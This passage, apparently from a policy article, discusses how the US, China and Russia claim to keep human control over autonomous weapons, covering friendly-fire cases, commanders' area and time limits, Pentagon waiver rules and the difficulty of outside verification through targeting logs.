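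A Patriot battery guarding a base today would probably qualify for the same exemption from senior review as the base defence gun. The exemption is limited to "materiel targets", but this does not protect people inside those targets, and both aircraft had people in them. Senator Gallego was therefore right to include semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations in his question about friendly fire.

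People make such mistakes without automation too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorized fire. It hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but opposes letting AI make the decision in close ground combat, because a machine can't infer what a person at a window intends.

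The story is weak evidence that people judge more accurately, since an experienced officer with plenty of information got it wrong. It is better evidence for keeping somebody responsible. Ramos immediately told the commander whose decision it had been. After the Hornet was destroyed, it was much harder to say who had decided to fire.

### The case for training, testing and limits

Armies can reply that critics focus too much on the last few seconds of an attack. A commander who spends a day choosing an empty stretch of sea, limits a weapon to one kind of warship and lets it operate for 20 minutes may control the result better than an operator who approves a target every four seconds. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes the Russian version of this argument, in which commanders oversee attacks by planning missions and keeping the authority to abort, without being in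 the loop for every attack. The Pentagon relies on similar measures, and its directive requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

This is a good argument, and the worked example supports it. Limits on area and time still apply when an operator is tired or trusts the computer. Ramos also accepts part of the argument, and thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. The dispute is mainly about weapons on land, where civilians and soldiers may be a few metres apart.

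But limits preserve control only if they are tight enough, and no government has published a figure for how tight they must be. For the tank-hunting munition, a commander could survey two square kilometres shortly before launch and have a fair idea of who was there. Surveying 100 square kilometres in the same way would take many more drones. Testing is also a weaker safeguard against an inventive enemy. Training can even add to the danger. The Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had been trained to trust the machine.

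Close control doesn't guarantee lawful attacks either. It allows operators to obey the law of war, but they must also be willing to. A Lieber Institute article cites Russia's fibre-optic drones, whose operators can break off an attack even under heavy jamming. Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 3,288, and casualties rose 120 per cent in a year. The article concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have weakened compliance with the law, but when operators deliberately steer drones at civilians, their attacks are evidence of their orders and intentions, and only weak evidence about the software.

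### Who may waive the rules

Only the United States has published a provision for a waiver. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant one under paragraph 4.2, but a commander in the field cannot. The waiver removes only the senior review, so the swarm would still have to meet the requirement for governable AI. Under paragraph 2.12.c, the heads of combatant commands also need senior approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

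*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as listed in AGORA, requires that Congress be notified of each waiver. It also adds legal reviews to the existing reporting requirements for lethal autonomous weapons. Both measures help only if someone in Congress reads the notices and objects, which would probably happen after the weapon had been used in war.

Neither China nor Russia has published an approval process, so neither has a published waiver. In both countries a senior official could presumably permit an exception, or the army could decide that its usual measures don't suit the situation. China's paper lets each state choose its own measures, so a state that relaxed a rule would still comply with the paper.

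### How outsiders could check

An inspector can count missiles, but can't see from the outside whether a drone waits for human approval. Changing a setting can take the human out of the loop on the same aircraft within hours. Wreckage helps only in extreme cases, such as the late V2Us, which had no modem, so nobody could have controlled them in flight. If they had carried one, the wreckage wouldn't have shown whether an operator used it.

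Outsiders could check most promises of human control only if they had records of what the software proposed, what the operator saw, how long the operator took and what the operator decided. The Senate committee's draft would require targeting records, which could help investigators after an attack like the one on the Hornet. Investigators could easily spot an operator who had approved 150 targets in ten minutes, for example.

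An army has good reason not to show these records to a rival, since they would reveal how its sensors work and how to deceive them. It could also edit the records before sharing them. Having each weapon sign its log electronically could make tampering easier to detect, but outsiders would still have to trust that the army had handed over every log. It might be more realistic to let a neutral body examine the records of one disputed attack, or to let allies inspect the tests of weapons based on their territory.

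None of the three governments has offered anything close to this. The Pentagon doesn't discuss its reviews of particular weapons, as DefenseScoop found in 2023. China suggested in 2022 that states exchange experience through case studies and workshops, and its November 2025 paper again supports sharing information and experience, without inspections.

Russia is more explicit. It would share its practice in legal reviews only voluntarily, and subject to limits for national security and trade secrets. In a June 2026 paper, Russia also warned against "arbitrary international oversight" and repeated its objection to explainability and traceability, the properties that would let an investigator reconstruct an attack. In the same paper, it complained that Western standards for "responsible" military AI "fail to clarify who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state is responsible. That criticism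 is fair, but it applies equally to Russia's promise of human control, which Russia alone defines, carries out and checks.

Russia lists transparency and confidence-building as possible subjects for further talks. The GGE could start with disclosures that don't reveal how a weapon works, such as the largest area an army lets a weapon search by itself, the longest time it lets the weapon search, or whether the army has put any weapon through its approval process in the past year. Outsiders couldn't confirm the figures, but a weapon recovered far outside the declared area would show that the area figure was false.
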